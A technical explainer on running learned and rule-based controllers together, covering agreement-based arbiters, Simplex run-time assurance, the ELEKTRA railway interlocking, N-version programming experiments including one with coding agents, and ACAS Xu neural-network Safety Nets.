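# Agreement-based arbitration between learned and rule-based controllers, and disagreement as a safety signal

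## How an agreement rule decides between two controllers

An agreement rule is a way of running two controllers in one machine. A controller is a program that turns measurements into commands. In a car that keeps its lane, the controller takes the car's position between the lane markings and puts out a steering angle, many times a second. Some machines carry two such programs for the same job. One is a learned controller, usually a neural network, whose mapping from measurements to commands came out of data or out of trial and error. The other is a rule-based controller, whose mapping an engineer wrote down as explicit rules, a physical model or a table. Under an agreement rule the machine acts on the learned command only if that command lies close to the rule-based one. The rule-based controller then serves as the reference, and a further component, the arbiter, receives both commands and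 settles what the machine does. (An arbiter could also mix the two commands in some proportion, as in the system of Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), but an agreement rule picks one.)

Engineers want both learned and rule-based controllers because they fail differently. Neural networks can control very well, but they can also go badly wrong on inputs unlike their training data. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety in deep-learning-powered autonomous systems* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) treats every network in a vehicle as untrustworthy by definition. Explicit rules are easier to inspect, but they cope poorly with several aims at once, such as making a left turn across traffic safe, quick and comfortable. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (Aksjonov and Kyrki, 2022) tests that left turn with a simulated car, whose rule-based controller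 is far smaller than its network. The controller keeps the car in its lane by adding 0.2 times the current lane-keeping error, 0.01 times the accumulated error and 0.02 times the error's rate of change. The network, which works the throttle, has three hidden layers of 128 neurons, and so more than 32,000 fitted weights.

### The rule and its settings

Let u_L be the learned output, u_R the reference output and d(u_L, u_R) the distance between them. For a steering angle the distance is just the difference in degrees. The designer chooses a tolerance e, the largest distance that still counts as agreement. Then:

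- if d(u_L, u_R) ≤ e, apply u_L;
- otherwise, use the fallback.

Suppose the reference output is 2.0 degrees and the tolerance, e, is 1 degree. A learned output of 2.6 degrees differs from the reference by 0.6 degrees, so the car steers 2.6 degrees. A learned output of −5 degrees, a turn the other way, differs by 7 degrees, so the arbiter rejects it. The fallback is the machine's response to a rejection, which may be to follow the reference, stop, slow down or call a human. For a lane-keeper, following the reference is the natural choice, at least at first, because a car on a bend still needs a steering angle. The disagreement rate is the share of decisions over a stated period in which the two outputs differ by more than e.

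A single bad reading can push the outputs apart for a fraction of a second. To keep the arbiter from reacting to every such blip, designers often add persistence, a length of time that a disagreement must last before the arbiter acts on it. The simplest version counts consecutive steps of disagreement. A smoother one keeps a running average of the gap, which is how *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) monitors the mismatch between a mobile network and its simulated copy. If each step retains a fraction β of the old average, and the gap jumps from zero to a constant size m, the average crosses the tolerance e after ln(1 − e/m) / ln β steps, rounded up. With β = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1 degree, a gap of 7 degrees takes 2 steps to cross it, while a gap of 1.5 degrees takes 11. The arbiter therefore responds faster to larger gaps, which is roughly what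 one would want.

But if the learned controller steers during the wait, a 7-degree error reaches the wheels until the timer runs out. It seems safer to let the reference take over at once and to require persistent disagreement only for more drastic responses, such as stopping the car or calling a human.

The return to the learned controller needs a timer too. *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems* (Lu and Mo, 2022) presents nearly a textbook agreement rule, which applies the learned command until its distance from the fallback command reaches a threshold M, then follows the fallback for a fixed t steps. Their related paper, *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (2022), shows why t should be greater than 1. The state oscillated around the threshold when the learned controller resumed immediately,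 but settled after a single switch when t was 30. The size of the system's state triggered the switch in that paper, rather than a mismatch between commands, but the lesson also applies to agreement rules.

### Five outcomes and two signals

The arbiter checks only whether the two outputs lie within e of each other, not whether either is correct. The table lists the combinations for a machine that follows the reference as its fallback.

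| Which output is right | What the arbiter detects | What the machine does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Agreement | Follows the learned output | Correct action |
| Only the reference | Disagreement | Follows the reference | The rule prevents an error |
| Only the learned controller | Disagreement | Follows the reference | The rule causes an error |
| Neither, and the outputs lie apart | Disagreement | Follows the reference | Error, with an alarm |
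| Neither, and the outputs agree | Agreement | Follows the learned output | Error, with no alarm |

Three of the five rows produce the same signal, so a disagreement does not show which controller has failed. Suppose the learned controller is wrong on 10 decisions in 1,000 and the reference on 2, never on the same decision, and that every error pushes the two outputs further apart than the tolerance. The arbiter then detects 12 disagreements. Using the reference's command each time corrects 10 errors and introduces 2. Stopping the car instead would avoid those 2 errors as well, but would cause 12 stops.

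The bottom row is the dangerous case because both controllers are wrong in the same way, which gives the same signal as normal operation. Independently written programs have also produced such shared errors. No tolerance setting reliably exposes them, because the two wrong outputs may be identical.

Both outputs can also be right and still lie far apart, a case the table leaves out. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side and the two controllers pick different sides, the arbiter raises an alarm although neither has made a mistake. Such false alarms are also harmful. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an automatic system that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives. During its development, one pilot indicated that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Allowing a wider tolerance between the controllers'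 outputs reduces false alarms but misses more errors.

### Does the learned controller add anything?

The strongest objection to agreement rules is that the combined machine may do no better than the reference alone. In the invented example, both err on 2 decisions in 1,000. If the tolerance is zero and the fallback follows the reference, the machine applies u_R whether or not the outputs match, because u_L equals u_R when they do. One could then remove the network without changing any command. A positive tolerance weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the applied command still stays within e of the reference. For example, if a network has learned to swerve around potholes and the swerve takes 7 degrees, a tolerance of 1 degree prevents it.

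There are four replies, and they are not equally good.

A learned controller can improve on the reference a fair amount while staying within the tolerance. A crude reference may steer in jerks, and a network allowed to deviate by one degree either way can smooth them out. Lu and Mo analyze this tradeoff for linear systems with random noise, measuring cost by the average squared size of the state and the commands. If the learned controller is good, the extra cost imposed by the arbiter shrinks roughly like exp(−cM²) as the tolerance M grows, where c is a constant of the system. If it is bad, the guaranteed upper bound on the cost rises with M². Widening the tolerance therefore quickly recovers a good controller's advantage but weakens the guarantee.

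Lu and Mo tested the rule in simulation on a simplified chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, with eight state variables and a fallback that always commands zero. One controller made the plant's state grow without limit when it ran alone, but the rule kept the state under control with M = 1 and t = 10. When the learned controller was the optimal one, the arbiter stepped in only occasionally. The "learned" controllers were formulas that Lu and Mo built for the test, so the result supports the rule's arithmetic but is weak evidence about trained networks.

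Another reply is to compare manoeuvres instead of numerical commands. In Aksjonov and Kyrki's left turn, the choice is between yielding to the oncoming car and cutting in front of it. A reference controller could check that choice exactly and leave the throttle to the network, so an exact match would no longer make the network redundant. However, this check does not give the full protection of a numerical tolerance, because two throttle commands can both amount to yielding and still differ greatly.

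Sometimes the reference is too large or too slow to run at every step. Model-predictive control, for example, solves an optimisation problem over the coming seconds before it issues each command. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists networks that imitate such a controller among the main families of learned control. Such a network runs faster than the controller it imitates, whatever the agreement tolerance. But the arbiter needs the reference's command, u_R, for each comparison, so it has to compare the two controllers in advance or on a sample of decisions, and the remaining decisions go unchecked.

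The remaining reply is that disagreement can serve as an alarm. This reply probably applies most widely, because it holds even if the learned controller's output never controls the vehicle. Lu and Mo chose to compare commands for this reason. In their setting nobody can measure the plant's state directly, and a large gap between the commands may indicate that the plant is becoming unstable. For linear controllers, the gap is at most a constant K times the size of the combined state (the plant's state together with the internal estimates of both controllers), so a gap of M proves that the combined state has a size of at least M/K. A small gap, however, doesn't rule out a large state. If one controller is a neural network, the alarm's value has to be measured, usually by its precision, the share of alarms that precede the event they are meant to predict.

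### How far accepted outputs can move the machine

The rule appeals to engineers because it has a bound that requires no knowledge of the learned controller. Suppose two cars start from the same place. The reference steers one throughout, and the other runs under the agreement rule with the reference as its fallback. Let g_k be the sideways gap between the two cars after k steps.

Two numbers describe the reference's behaviour. Left to itself, the reference shrinks any gap by a factor r at each step, with r below 1. And one extra unit of input moves the car by at most b. Since the arbiter never applies a command more than e away from the reference's, each step shrinks the old gap and adds at most b·e:

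g_{k+1} ≤ r·g_k + b·e

Starting from zero, the gap is at most b·e after one step, b·e·(1 + r) after two and b·e·(1 + r + r²) after three. The sum in brackets never reaches 1/(1 − r), so at every step

g_k < b·e / (1 − r).

With r = 0.9, b = 0.05 metres per degree and e = 1 degree, the bound is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 metres. A designer with only 0.3 metres of margin can solve the same formula for e, which gives a tolerance of 0.6 degrees.

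The derivation treats the learned command as the reference's command plus a disturbance. *TaSIL* (2022), a paper on training controllers to copy an expert, sets up its analysis the same way, as does Lu and Mo's safety proof. The shrinking property is a simple case of incremental input-to-state stability. Input-to-state stability means that the influence of the starting point fades and that bounded inputs have bounded effects. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that "incremental" means the property concerns the difference between two trajectories rather than the distance to a fixed point. These ideas are much older than today's networks, and Schoellig and colleagues still present them as foundations in 2026.

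The arbiter compares the outputs while the car is running, at the states the car actually reaches. This matters because closeness on recorded data does not bound the error in use. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for some systems that are stable in a strong incremental sense, every smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from an expert's recordings can do far worse in use than on the recordings. The error can grow by a factor of 1.05 per step, or about 130 over 100 steps, up to a ceiling.

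The assumptions may not hold. The bound is very sensitive to r. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.98 increases the bound from half a metre to 2.5 metres, enough to put the car in the next lane. If r exceeds 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) assumes stability to avoid this problem. The value of b also depends on speed, since a degree of steering moves a fast car further than a slow one.

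The gap can also fail to shrink at particular places. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) gives the example of an expert whose path forks around a circular obstacle. Near the fork, a nudge well within the tolerance can send the car around the other side, and the gap grows.

Worn or weak actuators can also make the assumption false. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (2026) reports simulations in which a four-rotor drone had to follow an abrupt step. One fallback completed all four test variants with normal motors but none with reduced motor authority, because its large corrections saturated the rotors and the drone's tilt grew out of control.

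A persistence requirement weakens the guarantee if the learned output keeps steering during the wait. With the numbers above, five steps at a gap of 7 degrees move the car up to 1.43 metres. The bound is also on distance from the path the reference would have taken, even if that path is wrong. If a false lane marking misleads both controllers by a metre, the car stays within half a metre of the wrong line.

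### Recoverable states instead of matching outputs

Many systems that protect a machine from an untrusted controller don't compare its commands with another controller's. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "run-time assurance" for mechanisms that check a controller's commands during operation and change them where safety requires it. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor accepts any command, even an unusual one, if the safe controller could still recover the machine afterward.

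An acceptable state must leave the machine able to avoid a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) define a recoverable set as a set of safe states that the machine never leaves under the safe controller. A machine in this set stays safe if the monitor accepts an untrusted command only when the next state is also in the set, and otherwise gives control to the safe controller. They also show that this test can be needlessly strict, because it rules out states from which only the untrusted controller can bring the machine back.

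The dive-recovery system for fighter aircraft works on this principle, with a human as the untrusted controller. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Until then, it had let the pilot fly in any way that kept a recovery possible.

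The two rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same command. For example, the learned output of −5 degrees, against a reference of 2.0, might come from the network steering round a pothole on a wide, empty road. The agreement rule rejects the command, but a Simplex monitor accepts it because one step puts the car only 0.35 metres from where the reference would have, and the safe controller can easily bring the car back.

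Suppose a lorry stands 58 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 metres per second, and both controllers hold that speed without responding to the lorry. Their steering angles differ by 0.6 degrees, so the agreement rule accepts the command. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 56.25 metres to stop. Another tenth of a second at full speed would leave only 55 metres, so the Simplex monitor rejects the command and brakes at once.

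It can do so only if it detects the lorry and has a usable model of the brakes. The agreement rule requires less because it works without a description of the danger. Nesti and colleagues ran into the difficulty of describing danger when they built Simplex systems around neural networks in 2026. They could calculate the region from which the safe controller recovers for a pendulum, but for a rover with a camera and a laser scanner they had to settle for a safety envelope, a monitor that limits speed and distance to obstacles. Aksjonov and Kyrki's car also runs its two controllers side by side, but it switches between them when it predicts a collision, regardless of how far apart their outputs are.

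*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes an arbiter that needs neither the matching nor the model. It chooses between a learned policy and a fallback using the learned policy's own estimate of future reward, and it randomly returns control to the fallback often enough to preserve the fallback's guarantee of reaching a goal. The learned policy can differ from the fallback by any amount, which answers the "adds nothing" objection. However, the guarantee does not cover collisions on the way to the goal.

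## Two different programs for one task: railway signalling and the 27-version experiment

Railway engineers were already relying on agreement between two programs in the 1980s, without a learned controller. The clearest example is ELEKTRA, an Austrian electronic interlocking, which is a system that keeps trains apart in a station or yard. It sets the points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another, and lets a signal show green only when the route beyond is safe. Alcatel Austria began developing ELEKTRA in 1985 and put the first one into operation in 1989 (Kantz and Koza, 1995, *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*).

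ELEKTRA has two channels, separate computing paths that run different software. One does the ordinary work of an interlocking, deciding which points to move and which signals to change. The other, known as a safety bag, checks whether the resulting command is safe. Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, describe a prototype of this checker with about 100 to 200 safety assertions, each written as an if-then rule. Such a rule might forbid moving a set of points while a train stands on them.

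An order goes out to the track only if it passes the check. Otherwise the points stay where they are and the signal stays red. Trains then wait, which is inconvenient but safe, whereas a car on a bend has no such easy fallback.

The safety bag outputs yes or no, so the arbiter needs no tolerance. The checker also doesn't need to be able to run the station. It is a list of forbidden moves, which can't route trains, so the objection that the combined machine can do no better than its reference largely doesn't apply.

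ELEKTRA also triplicates its hardware so that if one computer breaks, the other two keep the trains running. But three copies of one program all contain the same bugs, and only dissimilar software offers any protection against those.

About 15 of these interlockings were in operation by 1995. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reports one with 188 points at the Wels marshalling yard, which Alcatel called the largest electronic interlocking in operation in Austria. Thales' *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90*, a product page from the company that later sold ELEKTRA, still lists two different software channels and approval at SIL 4, the highest of four safety levels. The design was therefore practical enough to sell and certify for decades, but this is weak evidence about the safety bag, since a railway also runs safely if the first channel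 never issues a dangerous order. To judge the safety bag, one would want counts of the dangerous orders it stopped and the safe ones it stopped by mistake.

Neither channel is learned. The "artificial intelligence" in the 1987 title refers to hand-written rules. ELEKTRA is still the closest predecessor of today's agreement rules, because the safety bag checks an order without regard to how the other channel produced it. One could put a neural network in the first channel and leave the checker as it is. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, recommend roughly this for AI controllers, but they note that a monitor that checks outputs rejects any it can't recognise as acceptable, even when the AI's choice was the better one.

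### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Other systems of that period compared two complete programs. In the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, two microprocessors ran different software, and the system disconnected if the difference between their results stayed above a threshold for a preset time. Swedish State Railways used two programs around Gothenburg and switched signals to red if their results differed. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describes both examples and tests the independence assumption that such designs rely on.

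The general method is N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The usual reliability calculation assumed that the versions fail independently. Under that assumption, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs fail together once in a million.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Then all 27 programs ran on the same million random inputs. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and any difference from a heavily tested "gold" program counted as a failure.

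Six of the 27 programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of joint failures expected if the programs had failed independently, so joint failures were about ten times as common as expected, a difference of about 100 standard deviations.

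Individual pairs look much further from independent than the total does. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from California, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect about 0.3 joint failures (323 × 936 / 1,000,000). The table of common failures shows 323, so version 20 failed every time version 8 did.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One of these shared faults arose in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One affected program failed 231 times, including on all 37 inputs where another affected program failed. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged through earlier use.

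### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of the method, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized the experiment, calling the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem small. They cited UCLA's own study of six flight-control programs as a counterexample. The teams in that study removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

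In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson respond that the UCLA study counted faults but never tested whether failures coincide. Different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input. They add that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, so the six programs were similar by design. They also cite a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, whose analysts, including Kelly, also rejected the independence of failures.

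The NASA result seems to me the strongest point in the exchange, but

 one of Joseph's objections matters for agreement rules. Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the versions make *similar* errors at the same moment. Knight and Leveson reply that a system with no majority, and so no output, has failed as well. For an aircraft about to land, that is right. For a railway, which can turn its signals red, two programs that are wrong in different ways are much less dangerous than two that are wrong in the same way.

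Knight and Leveson defended the narrow conclusion that failures were not independent for this one problem, and that reliability figures that assume independence may therefore be too optimistic. They did not say that nobody should use N-version programming. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* still called fault correlation debatable.

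### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Some inputs are harder than others, and that alone is enough to break independence. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Assuming independence gives only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two programs from the same process fail together more often than independence predicts. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) credits this theory to Eckhardt and Lee, and a refinement to Littlewood and Miller. If two programs come from different processes, with difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the covariance of θ_A and θ_B replaces the variance. If that covariance is negative, the programs fail together less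 often than independence predicts.

The best theoretical reason to pair a learned controller with a rule-based one is that the two tend to fail on different inputs. But if both use images from the same dirty camera, the same inputs are hard for both. None of these early experiments measured such a pair.

Bishop also gives a reason to think results from the launch program overstate the problem. The program combines many conditions with OR, which hides a wrong "false" as long as another condition is true. Hidden errors in two programs therefore cause failures on the same inputs, those where all the other conditions are false. This could multiply joint failures by ten or a hundred. But the NASA programs had little scope for such masking, and a vote among three versions still failed about a quarter as often as a single version.

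In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the main experiment of the 1980s with 23 language models as the programmers, working in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Out of a million inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, against a prediction of 115. Many of the programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They computed the circle through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

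Changing the language or the model didn't reliably help. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But the worst group failed 419 times, because voting can't remove an error that most of the programs in the group share.

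### What agreement proves

Suppose a machine acts when two controllers agree and stops when they don't. The remaining danger is that both give the same wrong answer. For a yes-or-no decision, this happens whenever both are wrong, because two wrong answers always match. The probability that both are wrong equals the product of the two error rates only if the errors are independent.

If a learned controller errs on 5,000 decisions in a million, a reference errs on 1,000, and their errors are independent, then both are wrong on 0.005 × 0.001 of the decisions, or 5 in a million.

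Suppose instead that all errors fall on the hardest 1% of inputs. To keep the same overall error rates, the learned controller must err on half of those inputs and the reference on a tenth. Even if the two err independently on these inputs, both are wrong on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 of all decisions, or 500 in a million.

| Per million decisions | Independent errors | Errors on the same hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
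| Learned controller wrong | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Reference wrong | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Disagreements | 5,990 | 5,000 |
| Both wrong, no alarm | 5 | 500 |

The second machine makes a hundred times as many silent errors as the first, but its disagreement rate is lower, so an engineer who watched only that rate would wrongly think it slightly better. Its arbiter stops the machine 5,000 times and only halves the number of silent errors the reference would make alone.

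The two controllers can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, whether or not their errors are independent. Silent errors here therefore can't exceed 1,000 in a million, though that limit is far higher than the 5 in a million expected if the errors were independent.

### How to read rare disagreement

If two controllers rarely disagree, both may be good, they may share errors, or one may have learned to copy the other. In the last case, agreement shows only that the training worked. A network that perfectly imitates a reference controller with a 2% error rate is also wrong 2% of the time, but the two never disagree.

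A long run of trials without disagreement puts an upper bound on the likely disagreement rate. If the true rate is d, the chance of seeing no disagreements in n independent trials is (1 − d)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for d gives about 3/n. So after 10,000 trials without a disagreement, the rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and typical of later use, which driving data rarely are. A controller that issues 20 commands a second makes 72,000 decisions in an hour on an empty motorway, but nearly all of them are the same decision. The bound also does not cover errors that both controllers make. With exact matching, the disagreement rate limits only the difference between their error rates, so two controllers that never disagree have the same error rate, which may be high or low.

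Finding shared errors requires another source of truth, such as Knight and Leveson's gold program, but that source can also be wrong. Bishop reports that in a re-run of a project on nuclear reactor protection software, comparing programs against each other exposed 31 of 33 distinct faults. The comparison also revealed a common fault in the project's original "perfect" programs, which had gone undetected because an acceptance test was wrong.

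### When two correct programs disagree

Two correct programs can also disagree. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the rule is to brake when the total exceeds 0.6, one program brakes and the other doesn't. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (1989) that no one can guarantee consistent results when versions make such comparisons.

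Treating nearly equal numbers as equal only moves the threshold, and two results can still fall on either side of the new one. Knight and Leveson had given all their programmers a comparison function that did this. Four of them applied it to the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic, and their programs failed in borderline cases. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues found a similar problem. Their gold program tested the interior angle, while the failing programs ran an equivalent test on the complementary angle.

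A wider tolerance on the outputs doesn't help either, because full braking and no braking are far apart even when the underlying numbers are close. The programs could instead agree on the intermediate number before either compares it with the threshold. Bishop warns that such checkpoints constrain the designs and may make them less diverse.

Many machines can tolerate this problem. A reactor near its shutdown limit can safely trip now or a moment later, and new measurements soon resolve the disagreement, so requiring it to persist briefly before raising an alarm removes most of these alarms. Railway interlockings largely avoid the problem because they work with binary states, such as a signal being on or off. They can still have two correct answers, as when either of two trains could go first. Two complete programs might then pick different trains, whereas a safety bag only has to check that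 the chosen order is safe.

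## Aircraft collision avoidance: a network used only where it matches a table

ELEKTRA's safety bag checks each order as it arises. If a machine has few enough possible inputs to list, engineers can instead compare a neural network with the reference on every input before the machine enters service, then use the network only where the two matched. The most developed example comes from ACAS X, a family of systems that detect an approaching aircraft, called the intruder, and issue an instruction, called an advisory, for avoiding it. ACAS Xa, the intended successor to the TCAS II system on today's airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also command turns.

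### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS X takes its advisories from a table that engineers compute in advance. They model encounters as a Markov decision process, which specifies how likely and how undesirable each possible outcome of an action is. A computer uses this model to score every advisory in every situation. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the table and issues the advisory with the best score.

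For turns, the situation consists of seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which means that no manoeuvre is necessary, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

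The full result of the computation takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a horizontal table thinned by a factor of about 180 still needs at least 4 GiB of memory (about 4.3 GB), while a current flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 MB.

In the 2010s, researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Together the networks need less than 3 MB, but they only approximate the table. Katz and colleagues built a program that proves statements about networks or finds counterexamples, and it found an input on which one of the networks contradicted the table. The previous advisory was a weak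 left turn and the vertical separation was large, so the network should have advised the same turn again or declared the aircraft clear of conflict, but it did neither.

### Making every comparison in advance

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed keeping the networks and adding back the parts of the table that the networks get wrong, a design known as a Safety Net. To describe the version that Christensen and colleagues built in 2026, let T(x) be the table's advisory at a grid point x (one of the listed combinations of inputs), and let N(x) be the network's advisory at x.

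1. Train the network on all the grid points.
2. Run it on every grid point and compare N(x) with T(x).
3. Wherever the two differ, store x together with T(x).
4. In flight, round the measured situation to the nearest grid point and look for that point in the stored set. If it is there, issue the stored advisory. If not, run the network.

N(x) equals T(x) at every grid point outside the stored set, so the combined system always issues T(x). If a table has 1,000 grid points and the network matches it at 990 of them, the aircraft carries the network and ten exceptions.

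This is an agreement rule with a tolerance of zero and the reference as its fallback, so the objection that the learned controller adds nothing is fully correct about decisions. The network is there to save memory. A disagreement adds one entry to a list, whereas in a car or on a railway it may stop the vehicle or raise an alarm. Even a very poor network would be safe to use this way, although the list might then be as long as the table.

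The whole table serves as both training and test data. Networks are normally tested on data they have not seen, but that is unnecessary here because the network only has to memorise a finite table and will never receive an input from outside it.

### How much memory it saves

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems modelled on early prototypes of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. HCAS commands turns, and VCAS commands climbs and descents. Both are divided into subsystems, each with its own network. VCAS has one subsystem for each previous advisory, and HCAS has one for each combination of previous advisory and time. The researchers trained every network five times and kept the best run. All the training took about 77 hours of computing for HCAS and 269 for VCAS.

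| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Subsystems | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in each | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where network and table agree | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Mean run time on a processor | 20.2 µs | 46.4 µs |

The agreement rates imply about 7,500 stored exceptions for HCAS and 814,000 for VCAS. In VCAS, the exceptions take up 99.4% of the memory. In a table with 36 million entries, a difference of two percentage points in agreement changes the number of exceptions by about 720,000.

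Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, because ACAS X issues one advisory per second and both systems need less than a ten-thousandth of a second. They were slightly slower on a graphics processor, at 33.2 and 57.3 microseconds. These are averages on a fast workstation, and certification would need the worst case on a flight computer, but the margin is large.

The memory saving is harder to judge because Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB ACAS Xu table, while HCAS and VCAS have much smaller tables. Their comparison gives a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But HCAS has 2.15 million grid points in total, so a plain array that stores each point's advisory in one byte would take 2.05 MiB, less than the HCAS networks alone. The same kind of array for VCAS would take 34.8 MiB, less than a sixth of the size of the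 Safety Net.

To see when a network pays off, let n be the number of grid points, w the size of the networks in bytes, ε the disagreement rate and c the number of bytes per stored exception. The Safety Net needs w + ε·n·c bytes and the plain array needs n, so the Safety Net is smaller only if

w/n + ε·c < 1.

VCAS stores each exception in about 280 bytes, so the second term alone is 0.0223 × 280, or 6.2. Christensen and colleagues point out that 17 bytes would be enough, which would lower the term to 0.38 and, by their estimate, the whole system to about 20 MiB. No improvement in storage would help HCAS, because its w/n is already 1.57.

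Larger tables favour the network, since w/n shrinks as n grows. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, about 1,013 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid over the standard's full range would have about 1.2 billion points per subsystem, so even the plain array would need 1.2 GB. A Safety Net could save a lot of memory at that size if the network stayed as accurate, but a table with more inputs is also harder to learn. Christensen and colleagues warn that their sizes should not be taken as an estimate for the certified system.

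### Average agreement and agreement where it counts

An agreement rate of 97% or 99% is measured mostly on grid points where the aircraft are in no danger. Damour and colleagues found that the table's advisory was "clear of conflict" 95% of the time when the aircraft were more than 10,000 feet apart, but only 15% of the time when they were less than 5,000 feet apart. Their two selected network designs matched the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of points overall, but agreement fell as the aircraft came closer together.

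In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of situation separately. They compared five networks, one for each previous advisory, with the tables at every grid point.

| Network | Agreement where the table gives "clear of conflict" | Agreement where the table commands a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
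| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

So when the table's advisory was a turn, these networks gave a different advisory 30 to 43% of the time. Overall agreement can still be high. For example, if 95% of grid points are clear of conflict, and a network matches the table on 98% of those and 58% of the rest, its overall agreement is 96% (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.58). A program that always answered "clear of conflict" would reach 95% without ever advising a turn.

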